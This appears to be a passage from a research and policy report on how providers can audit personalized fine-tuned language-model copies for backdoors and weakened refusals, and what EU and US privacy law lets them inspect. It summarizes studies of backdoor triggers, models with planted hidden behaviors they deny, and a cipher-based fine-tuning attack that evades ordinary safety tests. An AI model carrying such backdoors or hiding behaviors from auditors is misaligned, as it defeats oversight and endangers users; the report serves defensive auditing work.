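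The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to find adapters for child abuse images without generating any such images, so they trained 957 adapters on harmless stand-ins such as faces of different ages, birds and textures. They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adapter of the target kind above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier that read only the leading directions averaged 0.976 across seven kinds of subject. It could not predict an adapter's rank or learning rate, so it was detecting the subject rather than the training settings.

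Two more results are relevant to drift. When the researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, although its own training data had included no adapters trained on mixtures. Weight screening can therefore detect the degree of a change. But a detector that looked for unusual adapters without using labels scored 0.49 on the face adapters, no better than guessing, compared with 0.96 on textures. This suggests that an adapter can differ in a way that matters for safety without looking unusual overall.

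### Perfect scores under matched conditions

For language models, the best result concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to react to the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". For each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they fitted a classifier to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind.

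The classifiers used five statistics for each of four matrices in an attention layer, 20 numbers in all. The five statistics were the largest singular value, the overall size of the weight change BA, the largest singular value's share of the total, the evenness of the singular values, and how far a few extreme entries dominate the matrix. A backdoor links one trigger to one response, which tends to concentrate the weight change in a few strong parts. The classifiers labeled all 300 test adapters correctly.

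These were favorable conditions. Each adapter changed a single late layer, the test adapters came from the same kinds of data as the training ones, and every model family needed its own classifier. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the screen and spread the change more evenly. Even with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, or 58,000 per million clean adapters.

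Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, looked for a change more closely related to lost refusals. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Fourteen came from DPO with the preferences reversed, so the model learned to favor either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. Another ten came from steering, which involves no training and instead writes the difference between the model's internal signals on contrasting prompts directly into A and B. The other four were older adapters.

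In the DPO experiments, the classifier separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 on 11 test adapters. It also distinguished the two kinds of reversed preference, though that test had only five adapters. When Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to the steered ones, the AUC was 0.00, because every steered adapter got a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. However, the steered adapters were broken and produced incoherent text. Llama Guard marked this text as unsafe almost every time, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. The result might have been different for a working adapter made by another method.

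The classifier with the perfect score may partly have learned to recognize DPO, because all the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and all the altered ones in that comparison came from DPO. If so, it could flag every copy from a provider that used DPO to teach copies their users' harmless tastes. Paul's comparison of the two reversed preferences avoids this problem because both used DPO with the same settings.

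A flag is also a weak indicator of danger. The adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6 percent of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy ones. Those trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied with only 15.3 percent, but the classifier labeled them as drifted with equal confidence.

A provider of personal copies can at least meet the matched conditions more easily than a public website, because it chooses the base model, rank and training method. It would need new labeled adapters whenever it changed any of these.

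### Comparing what two models would write

Running the copy, even briefly, can expose faults that a summary of its weights doesn't show. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested both approaches on versions of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. When the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the backdoored versions changed the request's web address, for instance to one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". GPT-6 Astra reviewed each version using a one-page summary and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

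One kind of page summarized the weights by listing the words that the weight change affected most, next to figures from clean fine-tuned models. The other kind compared the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models. Both were given six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and the page listed words to which the fine-tuned model gave at least twice the base model's probability in at least three tasks. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still showed up because training had also made the wrong address somewhat more likely in ordinary requests.

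| Models under review | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 47 with all weights trained, backdoored | 40 | 46 |
| 48 LoRA adapters, backdoored | 0 | 41 |
| 48 LoRA adapters, clean | 0 | 1 |

The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the half of the weight page that described a different part of the model was empty. Only seven of the 48 backdoored adapters' pages showed the wrong ending. This failure is consistent with the perfect scores of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, because their classifiers were trained on 100 backdoored adapters per family, while Bulut's reviewer saw no backdoored examples.

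Output comparison also takes little compute. The base model's results are the same for every copy, so a provider would have to run each copy only six times, without generating any text. The language model's review takes more compute, with about 8,500 input tokens per page.

The method depends heavily on the brief, though. When the brief allowed the new address, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 fully trained models from their weights, which was correct. A personal copy that learns from ratings or past conversations has no brief, because nobody has written down which changes the user wanted. A list of words that have become more likely would mostly show the user's vocabulary.

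A provider could apply the same idea to refusals by giving both models a harmful request followed by a standard refusal, then measuring how much lower the refusal's probability is in the copy. Bulut didn't test this. This check could raise false alarms about a copy that still refuses but words its refusals differently.

### Adapters on the wrong base model

Some faults can be found without analysing what the adapter learned. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether public adapters named the right base model and changed it by more than a negligible amount. They searched for adapters for one Llama model and one Mistral model and took 40 from each search. Only six of the 80 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 made almost no change.

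Many of the mismatched adapters were made for another version of the model and may work well on it. All 40 Mistral adapters failed, most because they specified an older version than the one the researchers had chosen. The audit therefore shows how often someone who picks an adapter from search results would get the wrong one, not how many adapters are defective.

A mismatch between an adapter and its base model can still do serious damage. A Llama 3.1 model that already combined four adapters fell from 61.5 to 38.1 percent accuracy on school mathematics when one made for Llama 3 was added. Comparing outputs on ten short prompts didn't reveal the problem, because the adapter changed the model's predictions no more than some sound adapters did. The mismatch was immediately clear from the base model's name in the adapter's settings file.

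A provider can do this check within its own fleet by a simple lookup if it records the base model version with every adapter revision, as MinT does. The check matters most after a base model update and when users bring adapters from elsewhere.

### Traces in a model's internal signals

Between reading the weights and reading the answers, an auditor can examine the signals inside a running model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 random passages of web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's signal:

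δ = mean( h_fine-tuned − h_base )

The passages had nothing to do with the training data, yet δ pointed to the data's subject. The researchers translated δ into words. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's signals while the model answered ordinary questions. When they did this with a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, it responded to a request for a clean joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

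An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject or aim in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Precise answers were rarer, at 30 percent for the first agent and 1 percent for the second.

The traces depend on narrow training data, in which every example has something in common. They shrank considerably when the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples. When there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, none of the agents reliably identified even the subject of the training. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace. The method might therefore work on a copy trained only to tag films but not on one trained on years of varied chats, which earlier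 experiments suggest is more likely to lose refusals. Where the method works, it reveals the subject of the user's data to the auditor, whether or not the copy is dangerous.

### Agents that investigate a copy

An auditing agent is a language model that plans its own investigation. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of 13 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight from known attacks and five from harmless data.

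Content filters let through every training example in the attacks. In one attack, the harmful examples were in a cipher, and the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers only to requests in that cipher, so an ordinary safety test would have found little wrong. The agent worked out the cipher from the data, used it to send both models a harmful request and decoded their replies.

The table shows how many audits flagged an attack when the researchers set the threshold to allow 1 percent false alarms.

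| What the agent could use | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| The data, questions, adapted harmful requests, summaries of the data and its own code | 56.2% |

The training data were the most useful single source of evidence, but for a personal copy they are the user's private records. Repeating the audit also helped. Using only the training data and questions to the models, a single agent caught 5.6 percent of the attacks, while a lead agent that reviewed ten separate audits caught 49.4 percent without a false alarm. But ten audits per copy would be expensive for a large number of copies.

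For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviors, such as sycophancy or a secret political loyalty, that the models don't admit to when asked. Their auditing agent found these behaviors more easily in models trained on invented documents than in those trained on demonstrations of the behavior. Personal records such as chats and emails seem closer to demonstrations, which would make a copy trained on them harder to audit.

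Attempts to plant a behavior also don't always succeed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. An agent may therefore miss a planted behavior because the model barely has it.

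Agents can also avoid false alarms by giving no verdict. Bulut describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined unaltered models and models backdoored by changing a few neurons. Astra flagged 73 percent of the 114 backdoored models, and Opus flagged 56 percent. Of the 103 unaltered models, Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 rather than judging any of them clean.

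### Why most flags would be false

Suppose one copy in 1,000 is bad, and a check flags 56.2 percent of bad copies and 1 percent of good ones. A fleet of a million has 1,000 bad copies, of which the check finds 562. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only 562 of the 10,552 flags, or 5.3 percent, are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = s·p / ( s·p + f·(1 − p) )

where p is the share of bad copies, s the share of them that the check detects, and f the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 9.1 percent, because almost all the errors come from the good copies. The answer depends mainly on how common bad copies are.

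| Bad copies in a million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 9,990 | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 5,620 | 9,900 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 56,200 | 9,000 | 86% |

Such a check could still save work. Sending the 330 harmful requests to all 10,552 flagged copies takes about 3.5 million answers, compared with 330 million for the whole fleet. One engine running at MinT's fastest rate would need about a week to produce the 3.5 million. The provider shouldn't restrict or reset a copy because of the first flag alone, since the copy is probably fine and its owner has most likely done nothing wrong. The check would also miss 438 bad copies, so the provider would still need to test a random sample of the unflagged ones.

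Running the same check again may not remove the false flags. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, every verdict stayed the same. A different check helps more if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, the two checks together would leave 316 correct flags and about 100 false ones, but would miss 684 bad copies.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, which Egler and colleagues ran on only five harmless models. For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.06 percent. Proving that would require testing more than 5,000 clean copies without a false alarm.

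### Planted faults and ordinary drift

Almost all of these experiments tested for faults that had been planted deliberately. A personal copy is more likely to lose some of its refusals by accident, to a degree that varies by user. Egler and colleagues came closest to testing this. One of their five harmless models had trained on Alpaca, the dataset that weakened refusals in many earlier experiments. The agent sometimes gave harmless models a high score because it had found real but mild damage to their safeguards. Egler and colleagues had to count these flags as false alarms, though they could be the most useful findings for a provider of personal copies.

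Mild faults are also harder to detect. In Bulut's fully trained models, the reviewer caught 15 of 16 backdoors when 22 percent of the training examples contained them, and 11 of 16 when 4 percent did. Some warning signs would be useless for checking LoRA adapters. For example, Bulut mentions an existing check for models whose refusals have been removed, but its weight signal responds to any low-rank change, which includes every LoRA adapter.

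A provider could train several hundred adapters on public or volunteered histories with its usual method, label each one by how often it refuses harmful requests, and fit a classifier to those labels. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that such a collection would contain many adapters with weakened refusals and many without. The steady rise in the scores for mixed faces gives some hope that a classifier could also detect partly weakened refusals.

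It could also learn to detect how much a copy was trained instead of whether it is unsafe. Among Paul's adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, ranking by the overall size of BA gave nearly the same order as ranking by harmful compliance, with a correlation of about 0.99. But size mostly reflected the number of training steps. In practice, a harmless user with a long history could have a larger BA than a new user whose copy had stopped refusing harmful requests. The provider would have to include many harmless users with long histories among its examples, and repeat the work for each new base model.

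## What may a provider inspect under privacy law?

In the European Union, a provider can probably run safety tests on a personal copy of a model without asking its owner each time, but it needs a much stronger justification to read the conversations used to train it. In the United States, the limits depend more on what the provider has promised its users. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a language-model adapter trained for one person, so these answers are based on general laws and on opinions about shared models.

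### Are the weights personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 4, storing such data counts as processing it. If an adapter is personal data, its provider needs a lawful reason even to keep the file, and the owner has rights over it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the data: that somebody extracts the person's data from the weights, and that the model reveals it in answer to a query. When assessing these risks, regulators must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to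 obtain the data.

The EDPB gives examples of models that can never count as anonymous. One is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. Another is any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A model that stores memories of its user in its weights fits the second description almost exactly.

An adapter trained only on film tags isn't designed to reveal anything about its owner, so the two-part test would apply, but the provider would struggle to pass it. The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to parameters among the evidence regulators should look for, and a personal adapter can have millions of parameters for a few hundred records. The provider's records also link each adapter to an account. A provider that claims an adapter is anonymous but can't document it may breach the GDPR's accountability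 rule.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data, for three main reasons. First, a model splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments ("M", "ia", "Mü", "ller") and learns only how fragments relate across its whole training text. Second, these fragments don't point to a particular person or that person's property, unlike the things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers. Third, extracting training data takes so much expertise, money and access to the original data that the law can disregard the possibility.

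All three arguments are weaker for an adapter tied to one account. Its training data come from one person, so they are not averaged with other people's data. The provider can look up whose adapter it is, just as a library can look up who holds a card number. The HmbBfDI itself uses library card numbers as an example of digits that count as personal data. The provider also does not need an elaborate attack to obtain personal data, because it has or had the training data, and an ordinary question can retrieve a fact from in-weight memory.

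The Hamburg paper mentions that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce their training data, but calls it doubtful that this proves storage in the legal sense. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), gives such reproduction more importance and warns that language models can repeat personal information word for word. Even on Hamburg's view, the GDPR covers training an adapter and the answers it produces. The two views differ on whether it also covers storing the adapter file and screening its weights.

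*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position, treating memorized data as personal only for those who have the prompt that retrieves it. The provider of a personal copy has the owner's name and history, so it can write such a prompt. An outside auditor who receives an unnamed adapter may not be able to. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice similarly accepted that data with the names replaced by codes may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. But an auditor who can question a copy with in-weight memory might learn the owner's name and employer from its answers, so a cautious provider would treat every adapter as personal data.

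### A lawful reason to inspect

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for processing personal data. Consent works badly for a mandatory safety check, because users must be free to refuse or withdraw consent. The contract with the user covers only the processing needed to deliver the service. A legal obligation is a valid ground only where EU or national law requires the processing. Most inspections would therefore probably rely on legitimate interests, for which the EDPB sets out a three-step test.

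First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB accepts improving threat detection in an information system as an example of such an interest. "Finding copies that help people make weapons" would be clear enough, but "improving our services" would be too vague.

Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose. Running a copy on standard test questions is therefore easier to justify than reading its owner's chats.

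Third, the provider has to weigh its interest against the user's. The more private the data, the more heavily the user's interest weighs against inspection. It also matters whether users could reasonably expect the check, and the EDPB warns that a notice in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to establish that. But benefits to the user count in favor of the check. The EDPB recognizes that a model can endanger the mental health of vulnerable people by recommending inappropriate content, so testing for this protects the same user whose privacy the test affects.

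The result depends on what the provider examines. No regulator has published a ranking for personal copies, but the test suggests the following one.

| What the provider examines | What it may learn about the owner | Are legitimate interests likely to be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model version, adapter settings, training dates | When and how much the owner used the service | Yes |
| The adapter's numbers | Possibly the subjects of the owner's data | Probably, for an automated screen |
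| Answers to standard harmful requests | Only what the copy happens to reveal | Probably |
| Conversations and training records | Almost anything, including facts about other people | Only with a specific suspicion, and not for sensitive data |

Article 9 is an additional obstacle for the last row. It prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and certain other matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which the EDPB quotes, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A year of someone's conversations with an assistant will almost certainly contain a sensitive item.

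The provider could ask for the owner's explicit consent, which is one of the exceptions. It would probably need this consent to train on the conversations anyway, so it could explain the safety checks in the same request. However, the owner can't consent for other people. If a friend's illness comes up in the owner's email, the friend has agreed to neither the training nor the inspection.

### Purpose, minimization and impact assessment

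Under the principle of purpose limitation, a provider can't collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the purposes, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Testing a user's copy of the model for faults is closely linked to making it, so the two purposes are probably compatible. Using flagged conversations to train a detector for all users' copies is harder to justify. Training the detector on conversation histories that users volunteered would avoid the problem.

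Data minimization limits the provider to personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. This favors checks that use little data, but it doesn't forbid a more extensive check when those fail. In experiments by Egler and colleagues, an auditing agent caught far more attacks by reading the training data than by questioning the models. A provider could cite this result to argue that it sometimes needs to read the data. The argument would be stronger for deliberate attacks, which the experiments covered, than for accidental drift. A provider should also consider methods that check a user's model while exposing less of that user's data.

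Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Training models on the private conversations of a million people would almost certainly qualify. The assessment has to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and explain how the provider will reduce them. If the risk remains high after those measures, the provider must consult its regulator before it starts processing. One assessment can cover many similar operations, so a provider could write one for all its users' models. If that assessment leaves out inspections of the models, the provider will have to assess them under pressure when the first dangerous model turns up.

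### Access, erasure and portability

Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which the Court of Justice has interpreted as a faithful and intelligible reproduction. Sending the owner the adapter would not be enough, because it is a file of millions of numbers and is not intelligible. The owner would learn more from the conversations, ratings and generated questions used to train the adapter, and an explanation of how the provider used them. The same right should cover a safety score that the provider keeps for that person's copy of the model.

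Article 17 lets owners demand erasure in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. If the adapter is personal data, the request covers the adapter as well as the chat history. Deleting the whole adapter satisfies the request more clearly than trying to remove one fact from the weights, which may leave traces. On the HmbBfDI's view of language models, however, a person can ask for the erasure of inputs and outputs but has no claim regarding the model itself.

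Erasure also conflicts with auditing. An investigator needs the adapter revision that produced a dangerous answer, but if a provider keeps 30 nightly revisions, each one records details of the owner's life. The GDPR lets a provider refuse erasure where it needs the data to comply with EU or national law, or to bring or defend legal claims. Neither exception justifies keeping every revision indefinitely in case somebody complains. Keeping revisions for a fixed period, and longer if they are under investigation, would be easier to defend.

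The right to portability under Article 20 is narrower, covering only data that the person provided, and only if the processing is automated and relies on consent or a contract. The EU regulators' guidelines count data that a service observed, such as search history, as provided, but not data that it inferred. An adapter is closer to inferred data, so the owner could probably take the chats and ratings to another provider but not the trained weights. Companies can offer more by contract, as River AI does by letting customers keep their checkpoints.

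If the provider trained the adapter unlawfully, using the adapter later may be unlawful too. When one company trains a model and another deploys it, the EDPB expects the deployer to check how the developer obtained the data, and to check more thoroughly if the deployment is risky. A company like Notion would have to do this check if it offered Engram's models. The HmbBfDI also disagrees on this point and holds only the developer responsible for violations in training.

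### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to many of these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under one proposal, data that could identify a person would not necessarily have counted as personal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary in favor of the AI provisions, describes two more. Article 88c would have made legitimate interests a basis for developing and operating AI, and Article 9(2)(k) would have allowed some use of sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training.

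In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor opposed the new definition and saw no need for the article on legitimate interests (Article 88c), according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide presentation from the privacy association IAPP. The member states at first agreed with them on both points. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that a draft of April 15 still explicitly opposed Article 88c.

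The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21, by which time they had changed their minds about AI. The position would allow sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards, and it brings back the AI article as Article 88bis. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

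noyb's *AI*, a statement from a privacy campaign group, attacks the new article for making almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful. The group acknowledges that the text refers to the right to object and to companies' duty to put the GDPR into practice, but points out that both would apply anyway. White describes the provisions more neutrally, as clarifying the lawful ground and the need for safeguards.

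None of this is law yet. Parliament has to agree on its position before the institutions can negotiate a final text. By October, its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, a report from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, described Parliament's talks as paused because of divisions within its largest group, the center-right EPP.

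If the Council's version became law, an adapter's status would stay the same. Legitimate interests would become a safer legal basis for inspecting and training personal copies. The exception for sensitive data might help less, because the Commission's version covered data that turn up incidentally, and a system that learns about someone's life collects such details on purpose.

### Duties that push towards inspection

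Some of the pressure to inspect comes from the GDPR itself, because Article 32 requires companies to test their security measures regularly. So if clients can talk to an owner's copy, the provider should check whether the copy reveals the owner's secrets.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat any later development of a model by the same provider as part of that model's life cycle. A developer that personalizes its own frontier model therefore can't easily argue that its duties end with the base model.

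A different company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation that trained the original. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a base model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

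and the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter on a million tokens of one person's history takes at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is five million times less. Even a million such adapters would together reach only a fifth of the threshold. With nightly training, the fleet's total would reach it in five nights, but the guidelines deal with modifications to one model and give no rule for adding up separate copies. A startup that trains personal adapters on an open model will therefore normally have none of these duties, although the adapters can weaken refusals just as much.

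Other rules in the AI Act don't depend on computation, including Article 5, which bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A copy that learned to encourage a susceptible teenager's harmful plans could fall under the ban. But the Act leaves the GDPR in force, and a duty to evaluate a model doesn't give the provider general permission to read users' conversations.

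Consumer law gives providers a financial incentive to test the models they personalize. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Victims can claim for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. A provider that retrains copies every night and never tests them would have a weak defense if one of them harmed its owner.

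Child-safety laws are more specific. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to take measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors. It defines these chatbots partly by their ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations, which a personal copy may well do. The law makes no exception for chatbots whose weights have changed since they were last tested.

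US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it. An inspection can therefore give a provider a reporting duty it didn't have before.

### Looking and disclosing in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorized access to stored messages, but exempts access that the service provider authorizes. Its rules on disclosure are stricter. A service open to the public may not give the contents of users' communications to others, except in cases such as consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, or an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A provider can therefore usually test a copy itself, but needs an exception to send the owner's chats to an outside auditor.

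How far this law covers conversations with an AI is unsettled. Part of it protects stored material only if the provider is not allowed to access it for anything other than storage and processing, so that protection may not apply if the terms of service let the provider train on conversations.

State wiretapping laws can be stricter when other people use the copy. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court let callers sue over an AI tool for call centers because they plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A client who chats with a lawyer's personal copy may never have seen the provider's terms, so the lawyer's consent may not be enough.

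California law also addresses the status of weights more directly than EU law does. Since January 2025, the state's Consumer Privacy Act has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, a description that fits in-weight memory well. Covered companies must delete personal information on request, with exceptions that include security and legal obligations.

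The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A provider risks a deception case if it promises never to look at users' copies and then does so, or if it advertises every copy as safe without testing any. The FTC's settlements can also require companies to delete trained models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts, and required the company to delete the models it had built with users' photos. For a personal copy, a similar order could mean deleting the adapter. In September 2025, the agency also ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

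Courts can override a provider's deletion policy. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

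The orders concerned text, but a court could also order a provider to preserve adapter revisions if they were evidence. Adapters would be much harder to de-identify than logs because they have no separate entry for the owner's name or address that software could replace.

### Legal limits, contracts and encryption

A provider that says it can't inspect a copy may mean that the law forbids it, that a contract does, or that it has no technical access. Each limit has a different remedy. Regulators or lawmakers can clarify a law, and the customer can change a contract. If only the user has the decryption key, neither a new law nor a new contract gives the provider access to copies already in use.

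Contracts with business customers often restrict a provider more than the law does. When a company processes personal data on a customer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which it acts only on the customer's documented instructions. If a law firm hired Engram on these terms, Engram could test whether the firm's model had stopped refusing requests it should refuse only if the instructions allowed it. If Engram decided on its own to read the firm's files for safety research, it would be responsible for that processing under the GDPR and would need its own lawful basis. The customer should therefore agree to safety tests when it signs the contract.

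A provider may be unable to inspect a copy of the model on the owner's phone, even if it is unencrypted, because the provider never receives it. PIN AI says its app works this way. The provider could add a test to the app and have it report the result, but the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent for access to information on a user's device unless the service the user asked for strictly needs it. According to White, the Council wants to lift the consent requirement where access is necessary for the device's security. That exception may not cover a test of whether the copy still refuses dangerous requests, because a copy that fails isn't obviously a threat to the phone.

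### One suspicious copy

Suppose an accountant in Germany has a personal copy of a language model, which runs on the provider's servers. The copy trains every night on her conversations and also answers her clients' questions. A client reports that the copy explained how to make a poison, and attaches the answer.

The provider can start with the client's report, since the client chose to share it. It can look up which adapter revision answered and stop that revision from being automatically deleted, without reading the accountant's conversations. It can then send the 330 standard harmful requests to this revision and to the base model, and might find that the revision answers 90 and the base model 3. Legitimate interests should cover this test, because the provider has a specific suspicion, other people are at risk, and the requests don't come from the accountant's data.

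This justifies acting to protect her clients before the provider knows the cause. The provider can switch the adapter off, leaving her with the base model, or restore the last revision that passes. It should tell her what it did and why.

If the provider wants to find the cause of a failure, it can test earlier revisions first. If Monday's revision passes and Tuesday's fails, only the records used in the training between them are relevant. These may include a client's tax problems or the user's own medical news, so the provider should ask for her explicit consent before anyone reads them. Her consent would not cover sensitive data about her clients. If she refuses, the provider can retrain the adapter without that night's records and test the result.

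She may instead object to the tests under Article 21. The provider would have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds that override her interests. Evidence that the copy gives strangers instructions for poison should qualify, but a vague suspicion would not. If she asks the provider to erase the adapter, it can delete the version in use at once. It can keep the failed revision and test results, but only as long as it needs them for a possible legal claim.

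If an automated screen raised the suspicion and no client complained, the provider should have a person review the test results before suspending the accountant's copy of the model. Most flags from such a screen may be false. Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and suspending a copy she needs for her work might have such an effect.

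If the copy ran only on her phone, the provider could ask her to run the 330 requests herself and share the score, and it could withhold further updates. She could decline, and her copy would keep working.

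## Can a copy be checked without exposing its user?

A provider can test a personal copy without letting anyone read the owner's conversations, or even the copy's answers. The most practical method is to run a fixed test inside protected hardware and release only the score. Researchers have tested a shared model this way and have run a private adapter in such hardware, but apparently nobody has combined the two. Other methods give an auditor less information about each copy or cost more.

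| Method | What the auditor learns | What can leak | Shown on adapters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test in protected hardware | One copy's score | The score, and everything else if someone breaks the hardware | Only for running an adapter, not for testing its safety |
| Test on the user's device, with noise added to the totals | Roughly how many copies fail | Very little about any one user | No |
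| Machine-written summaries of conversations | Common problems in real use | Private details that slip into a summary | No |
| Cryptographic proof of a test | One copy's score, with evidence that it is genuine | The score, and part of the weights with some methods | Only for training an adapter, not for testing its safety |

### What an answer can give away

The 330 standard harmful requests contain nothing about the owner, but the answers might. A copy trained on its owner's email could mention her bank or sign with her manager's name when asked to write a fraudulent email. Fine-tuning makes a copy more likely to produce text it was trained on, so a prompt on a subject the owner has written about can lead it to repeat her words.

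*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that memorization depends partly on how often a personal detail appears in the fine-tuning data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, including with LoRA, can make private data from earlier training recoverable again. A copy's answers during testing could therefore expose people other than its owner.

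A provider can measure this risk before it tests real users' copies. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes planting marked examples in the training data, such as two tokens that never otherwise appear side by side. The provider could plant such examples in volunteered histories, train adapters on those histories and count how many of the examples appear in the answers to the standard test.

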